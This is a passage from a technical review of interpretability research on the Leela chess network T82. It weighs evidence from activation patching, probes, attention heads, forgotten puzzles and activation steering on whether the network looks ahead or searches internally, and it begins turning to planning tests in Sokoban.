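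The log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. For a rook, the intervention removes about 1,800 weights, so the controls matter more here than they do for the single weight in L12H12. The control with other pieces is better than the random square, which is usually irrelevant to the position. A stricter test would block the landing square of another plausible move by the same piece.

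### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same form as an attention weight and trained it to find the 3rd move. With $h_y$ for the activations at square $y$ after some layer, and $t_1$ and $t_3$ for the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, the probe computes

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1}) + c\big).$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ each turn 768 numbers into 32, and $c$ is a learned bias. In the example, the probe starts from g6, scores all 64 squares and should give h4 the highest score. A second probe with its own parameters then finds the square $s_3$ from which the piece comes, in this case d4:

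$$P(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big((U' h_y)\cdot(V' h_{t_3}) + c'\big).$$

They trained the probes for each layer on 70 percent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy for the landing square mostly rises with depth and peaks at 92 percent after layer 12. On an untrained copy of T82 with random parameters it reaches only 15 percent. (The paper's abstract describes the 92 percent as accuracy for the whole move, but the curve is for the landing square.)

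The probe is right 15 percent of the time on an untrained network, compared with 1.6 percent for guessing among 64 squares, so even an untrained network gives it some useful information about the board. The probe's 92 percent accuracy on T82 shows that training made the 3rd move's landing square easy to read. But the untrained network lacks everything T82 has learned about chess, so this baseline doesn't show which part of that knowledge the probe relies on.

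### Later moves and different types of puzzle

Cruz repeated these measurements on longer lines and sorted the puzzles by where successive moves land. Each new square gets the next number, so the example, with moves to g6, g6 and h4, belongs to type 112. The sorting shows that T82 does not handle all three-move puzzles in the same way:

| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Most important heads |
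|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent moves to the 1st square, and the 3rd move lands elsewhere | Largest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Medium | None stands out |
| 122 | The 3rd move lands where the opponent has just moved | Smallest | None stands out |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Same square as the 1st move, so not separable | L11H10 and L11H13 |

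For five-move puzzles, the effect of the 5th move's square depends on the last three moves in the same way. The effect is strong in type 11223, where the opponent's second reply lands on the square of the 3rd move and the 5th move goes elsewhere, moderate in 11234, and weak in 11233. L12H12 also follows this pattern. In type 11223, it moves information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz concludes that the head responds to a relationship between successive moves, wherever in the line it occurs.

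The rule has exceptions. In type 12334, for example, it predicts that L12H12 will mainly carry information from the 5th move's square, but the head mainly carries information from the 3rd move's square. Cruz analysed types with as few as 50 puzzles and appears to have formed the rule on the same data that supports it, so the rule needs to be tested on new puzzles.

The evidence for the 7th move is much weaker. It comes from a separate set of about 2,200 seven-move puzzles, chosen with a looser filter that allows Little Demon 2 to assign the 1st move a probability of up to 20 percent. In type 1123456, where only the first two moves share a square, a probe predicted the 7th move's square only slightly better than a probe on a random network, and patching the square had a small effect. Cruz writes in the abstract that T82 can process positions "up to seven moves ahead", which is generous for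 results this close to the baseline. The evidence better supports lookahead to the 5th move, the player's third.

The network may look further ahead than a small patching effect suggests. A change that spoils the 1st move may leave the activations at the 7th move's square unchanged, so the network could represent the 7th move without the experiment showing it. Something similar may explain why patching the landing squares of the opponent's moves has little direct effect when those squares are distinct, even though a probe finds them with high accuracy in type 12345. The probe's accuracy is generally highest at layer 13.

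Some heads also behave differently when the line ends in mate. In type 112 puzzles, removing L12H12's weight from the 3rd move's square to the 1st does more damage if the puzzle ends in mate. L12H17 matters mainly in longer puzzles, and has more effect in those without a mate. Cruz takes this as a sign that T82 has mechanisms specific to checkmate.

The difference for L12H12 alone would not show specialisation, because the head could carry the same kind of information whether or not the 3rd move is mate. When that move is mate, the whole value of a sacrifice depends on it, so losing information about it should hurt more than it would in a line that wins a pawn or two. The opposite behaviour of L12H17 is harder to explain this way and makes some specialisation more likely. Neither result shows that the heads represent mate as a category, because mating moves also tend to be checks near the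 enemy king.

### Look-ahead or a multi-move pattern

A network might produce all these results without working through a line of play. One commenter on the post in which Jenner and colleagues announced their study suggests that T82 has learned multi-move patterns. The post *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) takes the same position.

On this view, the network learns during training that knight to g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. At first it will sometimes prefer the move even when the combination fails. With more examples it learns that the combination fails when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. The learned pattern then depends on the state of h4 and h6, so damaging the activations at h4 would weaken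 the preference for the knight move in this network too.

The commenter argues that the two accounts differ in how the network obtains the information, and that experiments of this kind cannot tell them apart even in principle. The practical difference is in how the network generalises. Suppose the training data never contained a bishop blocking this mate. A network that looks ahead could combine what it has learned about bishop moves and blocking checks to reject the sacrifice, while one with a library of patterns would play it.

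Jenner replied that there is no sharp boundary between the two. A network could learn the pattern for these exact squares only, or a version that also works in mirror image, with the king on a8. More generally still, it could learn that the pawn on h7 is effectively pinned when the h-file is dangerous, so it does not really protect g6. This would also cover captures on g6 by other pieces. Jenner described a spectrum from a lookup table to a tree search without any heuristics, with Leela far from both ends.

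The reply is persuasive as a description of what networks might learn, but it does not settle where T82 lies between pattern recognition and search. The commenter accepts that the boundary may be blurred, but maintains that the results are compatible with a network on the pattern-recognition side. Some of the experiments answer this objection better than others.

Look-ahead and pattern detection both predict the patching result at h4. Some of the information about h6 passes through h4 before it affects the move, which is slight evidence for look-ahead, since a pattern detector could have sent it straight to g6. But a detector built from smaller parts, such as "a rook on h4 would attack h8", might well use the same route.

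Both accounts also predict that a probe will succeed. A pattern for this combination has to involve h4 to tell a sound sacrifice from an unsound one, and a probe can detect that. But a single pair of matrices works for all 64 squares and every kind of piece, so T82 must mark the follow-up's landing square in a similar format across many different tactics. This suggests something more general than separately stored patterns, which would not require a shared format, although training might still produce one.

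The attention heads are the best evidence against the network relying on a large collection of separate patterns, and Jenner also relies mainly on them in the same exchange. L12H12 links the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's across different pieces and parts of the board. The piece-movement result goes further, showing that T82 uses information about what a particular piece would do on a square it has not reached. Blocking the rook heads at h4 matters because of a rook still on d4, while blocking the heads for other pieces matters little.

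Even this can be explained using only the current board. The squares a rook can reach in two moves are a fixed fact about the position, like the squares it attacks now, so a network could compute them and use them as another feature in a pattern. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments also cannot decide between planning and sophisticated pattern matching. L12H12's role at later moves suggests a mechanism that the network can reuse along a line, but its dependence on captures at the previous move's square suggests one specialised for sacrifices.

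The commenter proposed an experiment to test whether a network looks ahead or relies on patterns. A researcher would train the network both to choose moves and to predict whether a forced mate exists, but would leave one tactical motif out of the mate-prediction examples only. The network would still learn to play the mating moves. If it looks ahead, it should be able to follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate. If it relies on patterns, it should miss the mate, because it was never trained to connect this motif with mate. The commenter expects the network to fail. Jenner expects it to succeed for a narrow motif and is unsure about a broad one, such as all back-rank mates. Success would be ambiguous if the two outputs share most of their computation, because the network could then generalise to the missing motif without following the line.

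The existing experiments establish that T82 uses information about future moves to choose its current move on these puzzles. Damaging the information it stores at the destination square of the player's second move makes it less likely to find the first, and the effect is specific to that square and to the piece that will move there. This counts as look-ahead, but it is still unknown whether T82 gets the information through a procedure that would also work for unfamiliar tactics.

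The finding also covers only a small part of chess. The puzzles are the 2.5 percent that best separate T82 from a very weak network, and most of them involve a capture on the square of the first move. Jenner informally observed that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions, and notes that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on forgotten puzzles, where T82 goes on to choose the wrong move, and found similar effects.

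### Two candidate lines

Jenner describes how a network could look ahead without searching internally. It could follow one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a safe move chosen heuristically. Jenner strongly suspects that T82 sometimes compares lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence and did not manage to turn it into a systematic experiment.

Cruz tried to do so with puzzles in which T82 gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. In each line, T82 also had to give at least 70 percent to one reply and one follow-up. One of the lines had to be the correct solution. The 1st and 3rd moves of both lines had to land on four different squares so that patching could separate them. Cruz excluded solutions that end in mate because T82 seems to process those differently. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions. The altered boards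 for these puzzles had to make both first moves less attractive.

In puzzles with two lines, A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move raised the log-odds of A's first move, and patching the landing square of A's first move raised the log-odds of B's. Patching the landing square of B's third move often raised the log-odds of A's first move too, though the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one line. Cruz concludes that T82 considers several sequences of moves and takes into account the longer-term consequences of the alternative.

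The first part of this conclusion is reasonable. The squares of two different follow-ups affect the policy in the same position, so T82 seems to look ahead along more than one line at once. The groups Cruz plots contain only 36 to 111 puzzles each, but the effect is in the direction we would expect from look-ahead.

The effect of one line on the other does not require any comparison between them, however. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that weakens B's first move automatically strengthens A's. Suppose both moves have a probability of 45 percent and all the others share the remaining 10. If patching B's follow-up lowers the logit of B's first move by 1 and changes no other logit, the probability of A's first move becomes

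$$\frac{45}{45 + 45/e + 10} \approx 0.63.$$

The log-odds of A rise by about 0.73, although the network's calculation for A has not changed. A network that scored each first move separately, based on that move's follow-up, would give Cruz's result.

Internal search would require T82 to score moves by evaluating the positions to which their lines lead, and Cruz's experiment does not measure whether it does this. One could call the softmax itself a comparison of lines, but it is not evidence of search, because every policy network ends with a softmax, including one that scores moves by pattern recognition alone.

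Cruz's analysis of L12H12 also points towards separate scoring. In the puzzles with two lines, the head carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square within each line, but not significantly between lines. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* likewise describes Leela's reasoning as parallel and finds this consistent with the design of its policy head.

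There is an apparent exception in some positions Cruz composed, where two different first moves both force mate in two. In these, L12H12 also linked the 3rd move's square of one line with the 1st move's square of the other. These handmade positions are too few to support a general conclusion, and a large attention weight is only correlational evidence. T82 sometimes chose neither mate, even in simple positions. Cruz suggests that such positions may never have appeared in its training, because none appears among the 4 million Lichess puzzles. But Lichess selects puzzles with a single winning move, so their absence there does not show that they are rare in games.

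A better measure could distinguish between the two explanations for the 609 puzzles. On each board, a researcher could measure the logit of A's first move minus the average logit of several moves in neither line. If patching B's follow-up leaves this difference unchanged, the lines affect each other only through the softmax. If the difference grows, B's prospects influence A's score inside the network. The researcher could then look for the layer where this happens and test whether the influence depends on how good B's final position is.

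## What the chosen move can and cannot show about search

T82 plays strong chess in a single pass, but this is weak evidence that it searches internally. It learned to match how often an external search visited each move, and those visit counts don't record which lines the search rejected or in what order it examined them. Any internal calculation that produces the right probabilities gets the same low loss, so the moves of a policy trained on search results will resemble those of a search whatever the policy computes.

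### Strength without external search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of imitation at large scale in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They collected 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, producing 15.3 billion scored moves. They trained transformers to predict the score from the position and the move. The largest has 270 million parameters and is the kind of network that Lomasov and colleagues probed. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score. The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against humans on Lichess and solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right.

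Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot explain the result. That holds for whole boards, but a network can also store patterns that recur on new boards, such as a king trapped behind its own pawns. They also conclude that the network has learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. Its outputs do approximate Stockfish's, but it could compute them by very different steps.

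They also tested smaller networks of different depths, because a deeper network might perform more steps of an iterative calculation such as search. Puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. Accuracy did not improve beyond 16 layers, so the results give no sign of a deeper search. However, they kept the number of parameters constant, so the deepest network also had the narrowest layers.

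The Lichess rating partly reflects moves chosen by Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every forced mate as a 100 percent chance of winning, so the labels did not favour a mate in three over a mate in five. The network could therefore switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. To prevent this, the program played Stockfish's choice among the network's five best moves when all five scored above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this. A network trained on such labels may play a slow mate even if its activations encode a faster one.

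In a tournament, Ruoss and colleagues compared Leela and AlphaZero with and without Monte Carlo tree search. (They describe T82 as convolutional, but it is a transformer.)

| How the program chooses | Leela rating | Leela puzzles solved | AlphaZero rating | AlphaZero puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, one pass | 2,292 | 88.6% | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| Best value after each legal move | 2,418 | 95.9% | 1,992 | 82.0% |
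| Tree search, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% | 2,470 | 95.6% |

The second row is an external search one move deep, and it solves many puzzles that the policy misses. The search would add little if the policy compared the positions after each move as accurately as the value head does, so any such comparison inside a single pass must be incomplete. The gain doesn't rule out a partial comparison, because the external search also runs all the layers again on boards one move closer to the end of the tactic.

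A similar gap appears in simpler games with known solutions. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) compares AlphaZero's policy with one based on its value estimates in Connect Four and two sizes of tic-tac-toe, measuring the difference with the same formula as the tuned lens. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which uses the same measure, reports that AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally with search, but that its policy alone remained suboptimal. Its value estimates were also poor for positions it had rarely or never visited. An engine's strength with search is therefore a poor guide to what its network can do in one pass.

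### Composed mates

Longer mates test look-ahead better than a mate in one does, but a network can still choose the right first move without representing the moves that follow. Many puzzle solutions start with a check or a sacrifice near the enemy king, so a network that favours such moves will find some of them.

The commenter who attributed T82's behaviour to multi-move patterns devised a test of whether Leela's network has found the mate when it picks the first move of a combination. If it has, its value head should also predict a win. If the move is only a learned response to similar positions, the predicted chance of winning may be moderate or low.

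The test used problems by chess composers, who try to make the solution hard to guess. The positions also look different from those in ordinary games, so a network that generalises poorly should do badly on them. The commenter collected 193,704 problems from a German association's website, removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. In many of these, White wins easily and the hard part is mating quickly, which Leela was not trained to do. The final set therefore contains only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 are mates in fewer than ten moves.

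The network's top move was correct in just over half of the 1,895 problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer mates are usually harder for human solvers and for chess engines that search. In the mate problems, its average predicted chance of winning was about 40 percent when it chose the right move, whatever the mate's length, and about 30 percent when it missed. Even in solved problems, the prediction fell to zero when White was far enough behind in material.

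The commenter inferred that Leela recognises attacking potential without working out the winning line, and that deliberate calculation cannot account for a substantial part of its strength. The value estimates support this better than the effect of mate length does. The commenter explains that a composer has only a few moves in a short mate to show something clever, so the first move tends to be more surprising. A researcher could separate length from surprise by comparing short and long mates whose first moves get similar probabilities from a much weaker network.

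Jenner replied that many of these problems are probably too hard for Leela, and that it may get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even to a player who doesn't know why it works. Jenner and colleagues had discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve for this reason, which made a correct move on the remaining puzzles better evidence that Leela had noticed the tactic. Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, but did not accept that the test had ruled out a larger part.

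The commenter conceded that the results also fit a mixture in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. Suppose look-ahead solves 10 percent of the problems and habit finds the first move in half of the rest. The network then solves

$$0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.55$$

of the problems, and look-ahead accounts for 18 percent of its successes. If the value head predicts a 95 percent chance of winning when look-ahead finds the mate and 30 percent otherwise, the averages are

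$$0.18 \times 95 + 0.82 \times 30 \approx 42 \text{ percent for solved problems}$$

and 30 percent for missed ones, close to the observed values.

The averages alone cannot rule out that the network finds the mate in a minority of problems. If its predictions differed sharply between those problems and the rest, the solved problems would include a group with very high predictions. The commenter found no large difference between the distributions of predictions for solved and missed problems, so a sizeable group of this kind is unlikely.

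Another proposal was to retrain Leela on helpmates, problems in which both sides cooperate to mate one of the kings. Look-ahead should transfer to this task, while patterns learned from normal play should be mostly useless. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mainly because of something close to pattern recognition, so this result would be hard to interpret.

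### Positions outside the training data

A search can apply the rules of chess to any board, so a network's success on unfamiliar boards might suggest that it searches. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested another 270-million-parameter transformer on such boards in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained it to predict Stockfish's best move and removed from the training data all positions that can only arise after a pawn promotion, such as those where White has three queens or where one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

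The network fully solved 54.7 percent of 1,000 puzzles with such positions, compared with 58.8 percent of 1,000 ordinary puzzles. The gap is 1.9 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. The network clearly generalises beyond the kinds of boards it trained on, but this doesn't require search. A third queen on the far side of the board doesn't change the geometry of a back-row mate, so a pattern that covers only the squares near the king would still work.

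Unlike T82, the network can choose illegal moves, and it did so in four of the 1,000 puzzles, each time by moving a pinned piece. In one, it moved Black's queen from d5 to g2, where it would give mate, but the move is illegal because it exposes Black's king to White's queen on b3. The network seems to have recognised the mating pattern without taking the pin into account. It chose a legal move in 338 of the 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board.

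Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play full games of Chess960, the variant with a shuffled back row, against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. The network finished between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. On Lichess, where it played humans and other programs, its ratings in the two games were almost the same (1,550 and 1,571).

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position, while people rely on familiar patterns and openings and so, like the network, play worse in Chess960. This is plausible, and it suggests that much of the network's play also depends on familiar positions. But Lichess rates standard chess and Chess960 separately, so equal ratings don't mean equal skill. The network was better than 48.5 percent of players in standard chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960.

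The network did much worse in more extreme tests. On boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, it chose a legal move 90.2 percent of the time but matched Stockfish's first choice in only 2 percent of positions. White's advantage there is so large that many moves probably win, so the 2 percent figure understates how well the network plays. But its move was among even Stockfish's ten best only 13.8 percent of the time.

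### Errors in solved endgames

Wrong moves can show more about how a move was calculated, because different methods fail on different positions. A search with limited computation should reliably find short wins and sometimes miss long ones. Haque, Wei and Müller checked this in *On the Road to Perfection?*, using endgames with three or four pieces, where a database gives the result of perfect play. They tested an older Leela network, with the same two outputs as AlphaZero's, on every non-trivial position, and counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

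In queen against rook endgames, the policy made 4,011 mistakes in about 1.58 million positions, and 400 simulations of tree search reduced the number of mistakes to 46. Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by depth, which for a winning position is the number of moves to mate. The policy made mistakes at both shallow and greater depths, and its error rate was higher at depths with fewer positions. With search, mistakes occurred only at greater depths.

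We would expect this pattern if the policy had learned from examples and did worst where it had few. However, the number of positions in the database is only a proxy for how often they occurred in training, which Haque and colleagues had not yet measured. The errors at shallow depths suggest that this network could not reliably look ahead even a short distance, at least in these endgames. T82 is newer and has a different architecture, so it may behave differently.

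Two of their examples show that policy and value can disagree. In the first, White has a king on a7 and a queen on d3, and Black, to move, has a king on c6 and a queen on h1. Queen to g1 wins, while queen to a1 only draws. The policy gives the drawing move a slightly higher probability, 10.7 percent compared with 9.7 percent for the winning move. But the value is much higher after the winning move, 0.35 compared with 0.01, so the search corrects the policy after a few simulations.

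In the other example, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, and the policy gives this move the highest probability, 35.6 percent. Moving the king to b3 only draws, but the value head rates the resulting position higher, at 0.15 compared with 0.11 after the pawn push. The search chooses the drawing move with up to 1,600 simulations, and consistently chooses the winning move only from 2,700 onwards. A policy can therefore choose a winning move even when the value head underrates the resulting position.

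### Forgotten puzzles

The most detailed evidence from wrong moves comes from forgotten puzzles, where the correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of them, excluding mates in one. Their filter was like that of Jenner and colleagues, except that T82 had to get the first move wrong and the later moves right. The same procedure gave 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

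Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6 percent end in mate, and about half of those are mates in two. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 percent, and T82 plays a quiet move instead in 68.3 percent. Other Leela networks of different sizes also have forgotten puzzles.

In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move usually loses first place very late. It ranks first in 43.7 percent of them after layer 13 and in 63.4 percent after the attention step of layer 14, the last layer. The feed-forward step that follows displaces it wherever it still ranks first. Even so, layer 14 helps on average. In 23.3 percent of the solved puzzles, or about 5,500, the correct move reaches first place only at this layer, while the layer displaces it in about 3,800 forgotten puzzles.

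A move might rank first at an intermediate layer by accident, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe predicted the landing square of the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Probes on an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may reflect harder positions. In 85.9 percent of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's landing square had a larger effect than 95 percent of patches to random squares.

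They also cut the link in head 12 of layer 12 that carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's. They did this in 2,068 puzzles where the patching test had found look-ahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13:

| What they cut | Correct move no longer first after layer 13 |
|---|---|
| The link between the 3rd and 1st moves in layer 12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other links in that head | 9.8% |
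| The strongest other link in that head | 5.8% |
| The link in layer 12 and a similar one in layer 13 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other link in each of those two heads | 7.5% |

Look-ahead therefore helps rank the correct move first in a substantial share of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues go further and conclude that T82 computes the correct solution but does not use it. In more than half of these cases, however, the correct move stays first even without both links. As they point out, the information may reach the 1st move's square by other routes. The move may also rank first for reasons unrelated to its continuation.

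### What the value head predicts

In 97.0 percent of forgotten puzzles, T82's value head gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the position after T82's chosen move. This may sound as if the network knew the answer all along, but the comparison requires a separate pass on each new board, with the sacrifice already played. The value at the puzzle position itself tells a different story:

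| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

In the average forgotten puzzle, T82 rates a loss as more likely than a win before the sacrifice. The gap between solved and forgotten puzzles is about 41 points, compared with 10 points between solved and missed composed problems. This fits Jenner's argument that, once the easy puzzles are removed, a correct move is better evidence that the network detected the tactic. But part of the gap comes from the filter, which keeps solved puzzles only when T82 strongly favours the correct moves.

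Sandmann and colleagues explain the low win probability using the Bellman equation, which says that a position's value under a policy is the average value of the positions it leads to, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m)\, V(s_m)$$

Here $s_m$ is the position after move $m$, and its value is from the original player's side. In the average forgotten puzzle, the correct move has a probability of 16.9 percent and leads to a position with a 75.7 percent chance of winning, so it contributes 12.8 percentage points to the sum. The other moves bring the total to 23.0 percent, close to the value head's direct prediction of 21.6 percent. On this view, the value head predicts few wins because T82's policy would usually miss the solution.

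The averages agree, but individual positions can differ widely. In puzzle 00aD1, a mate in two, the policy gives the queen sacrifice that forces mate a probability of 36 percent, and the value head predicts a 99.3 percent chance of winning after it. The sacrifice alone should therefore contribute about 36 points to the win probability. Yet before the sacrifice, the value head predicts only an 8.3 percent chance of winning and an 81.1 percent chance of losing.

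The Bellman equation also doesn't explain why the low prediction would be right. The value head learned from games in which search chose the moves, and search would nearly always find these solutions, so an accurate prediction should be close to a win. Both heads get these positions wrong in the same direction, which suggests that the network's final activations don't contain a clear result for the winning line. The last layer may have removed that result, which a researcher could test by applying the lens to the value head after layer 13. If the predicted chance of winning is high there, the network probably computed that the sacrifice wins, and the last layer then suppressed that result.

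### The training target

T82 might also miss these moves because its training rewards something other than solving puzzles. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues took each forgotten puzzle and ran the same search that Leela used to produce its training data. The search put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, which received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the policy would have learned to choose the solution.

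This rules out the training target as the reason for the mistakes. It also shows the limits of the argument from training, because T82 learned to predict the results of search but doesn't give the result that search would on these positions. The reading after layer 13 has a lower loss relative to the target than the final policy does in 77.5 percent of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3 percent of solved ones. The last layer improves the policy on typical positions, which probably dominate the training data, so training may have done little to correct its effect on rare sacrifices.

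A small amount of external search is enough to recover many of the missing solutions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the complete engine with different budgets, using either the final policy or the policy read after layer 13:

| Positions the search may examine | Forgotten puzzles solved, final policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
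| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

T82 scores 0 percent because the puzzles were selected to be ones it fails. The next row is more informative. If T82 searched even eight positions within one pass and acted on the result, it should solve about half of these puzzles, but it solves none. It could still search internally in other positions, or search here and fail to use the result.

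### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to learned preferences for safe play. In Lin and colleagues' example from BT4, a pawn that protected the queen and sheltered the king also seemed to make a mate in one less attractive. To study such preferences over many positions, Sandmann and colleagues used four terms from Stockfish 8's evaluation: the player's own king safety, the opponent's king safety, the player's threats and the opponent's threats. For a term $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they computed

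$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where $\pi_\ell$ is the policy the lens reads after that layer. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to one that worsens it by 30, then $\Delta c_\ell$ is $14 - 9 = 5$.

On 10,000 positions from games between engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift coincides with the override, but that doesn't show that one causes the other.

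They therefore changed the activations. For each term and layer, they found the direction $v$ that most increases the final policy's preference for the term, averaged over many positions. They then added a multiple of it to every square:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \bar n\, v$$

Here $\bar n$ is the average size of the activations and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the preference. They chose $\alpha$ on one half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, measured the effect on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

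The best result came from making T82 less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13, which raised the solve rate from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, well above the average for random directions. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles outside this general set. The intervention clearly affects what makes T82 reject the correct moves, but it is less clear that it uncovers solutions the network had already computed.

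In the general set, steering solved 519 additional puzzles and lost 129 that T82 had solved before. It solved 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 percent of those that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that about 280 of the gains were forgotten puzzles and about 240 were puzzles that no layer had solved. Restoring a move that an earlier layer had ranked first therefore can't explain nearly half of the gains. In some of those puzzles, an intermediate layer may have ranked the correct move just below first, but steering may also have made T82 more willing to sacrifice in general.

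A network that simply chose more captures, checks and sacrifices would solve more of the forgotten puzzles, even if it could not tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones, because 98.3 percent of the solutions begin with such a move. The change also does some harm, as the 129 lost puzzles show, and it could do more in ordinary games, where most sacrifices fail.

Sandmann and colleagues examined a related objection, that their terms merely mark certain types of move. Terms that better separated captures, checks, sacrifices or quiet moves from other moves tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts, so a preference for certain types of move does not explain the whole effect. The analysis does not show whether steering favours sound sacrifices over unsound ones.

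The altered boards from the patching experiments, where a small change makes the solution fail, could test what steering does. If steering makes the sacrifice more likely by the same amount on the original and altered boards, it adds a bias toward aggressive moves. If it does so mainly on the original boards, where the sacrifice works, it gives more influence to information the network already has about the continuation.

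One result supports the override account. Steering at layer 2 towards exposing the enemy king was almost as effective, giving a solve rate of 92.1 percent. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the correct move's log-odds hardly changed through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain came in the final layer. The steering therefore works mainly by weakening the late rejection of the move, rather than by helping the network find a better solution.

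A preference for safe play thus probably contributes to the override, but the word "override" can suggest more certainty inside the network than the evidence supports. Suppose only 2 percent of queen sacrifices in similar positions are sound, and look-ahead along the winning line multiplies the odds that this one is sound by ten. The odds are then $10 \times 2/98 \approx 0.20$, a probability of 17 percent, and the network may still rate a quiet move higher. In this case, the network had some evidence for the sacrifice, but a preference that is usually right outweighed it, and there was no finished solution to discard.

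A completed search for a mate in two would give a definite answer, and a general preference for safety should not outweigh a forced mate. T82 misses such mates even though it represents the mating move. This suggests that its look-ahead supplies partial evidence, and that it does not run an internal search that checks every reply and acts on the result.

### Comparing the three explanations

The table summarises which conclusions each kind of observation can support. Success on unfamiliar positions is stronger evidence of internal search when it also improves as the network gets more computation. Researchers have tested for this improvement in other games.

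| Observation | Pattern recognition | Look-ahead | Internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct move | Enough to explain it when the first move looks natural | Some support if a weak network misses the move | No support beyond that for look-ahead |
| Wrong move | Expected when a good habit has a rare exception, such as a sound sacrifice | Compatible if the network represents the line but other preferences outweigh it | Evidence against a reliable search if the network misses a short forced mate |
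| Confident value | Enough to explain it when material or an exposed king already suggests a win | Some support if confidence depends on a mate that these features don't reveal | Support only if confidence also depends on evaluating and comparing several lines |
| Success on unfamiliar positions | Enough to explain it if familiar local patterns still apply | Some support if the tactic itself is new to the network | Some support if the new tactic requires a comparison of several lines |

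## Stronger tests of planning in Sokoban and Go

T82 runs each layer only once, so researchers cannot give it more time on a puzzle it fails to solve. A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly and keeps the results in memory, so it can run for longer on an unchanged board. If the repetitions build or improve a plan, adding more before the first move should help the network solve more puzzles. A network that only recognises good moves should gain little from them, because the board has not changed.

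The best-studied network of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. One push that looks like progress can make the level unsolvable, so planning ahead matters from the first few moves. Because there is no opponent, a plan is a sequence of the player's own moves.

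### Extra time before the first move

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced both the network and the test. The usual version of their network, the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three convolutional layers and runs them three times for every move. Each run is called a tick. If $x_t$ is the encoded board before move $t$ and $s$ is the memory, then

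$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, x_t), x_t), x_t),$$

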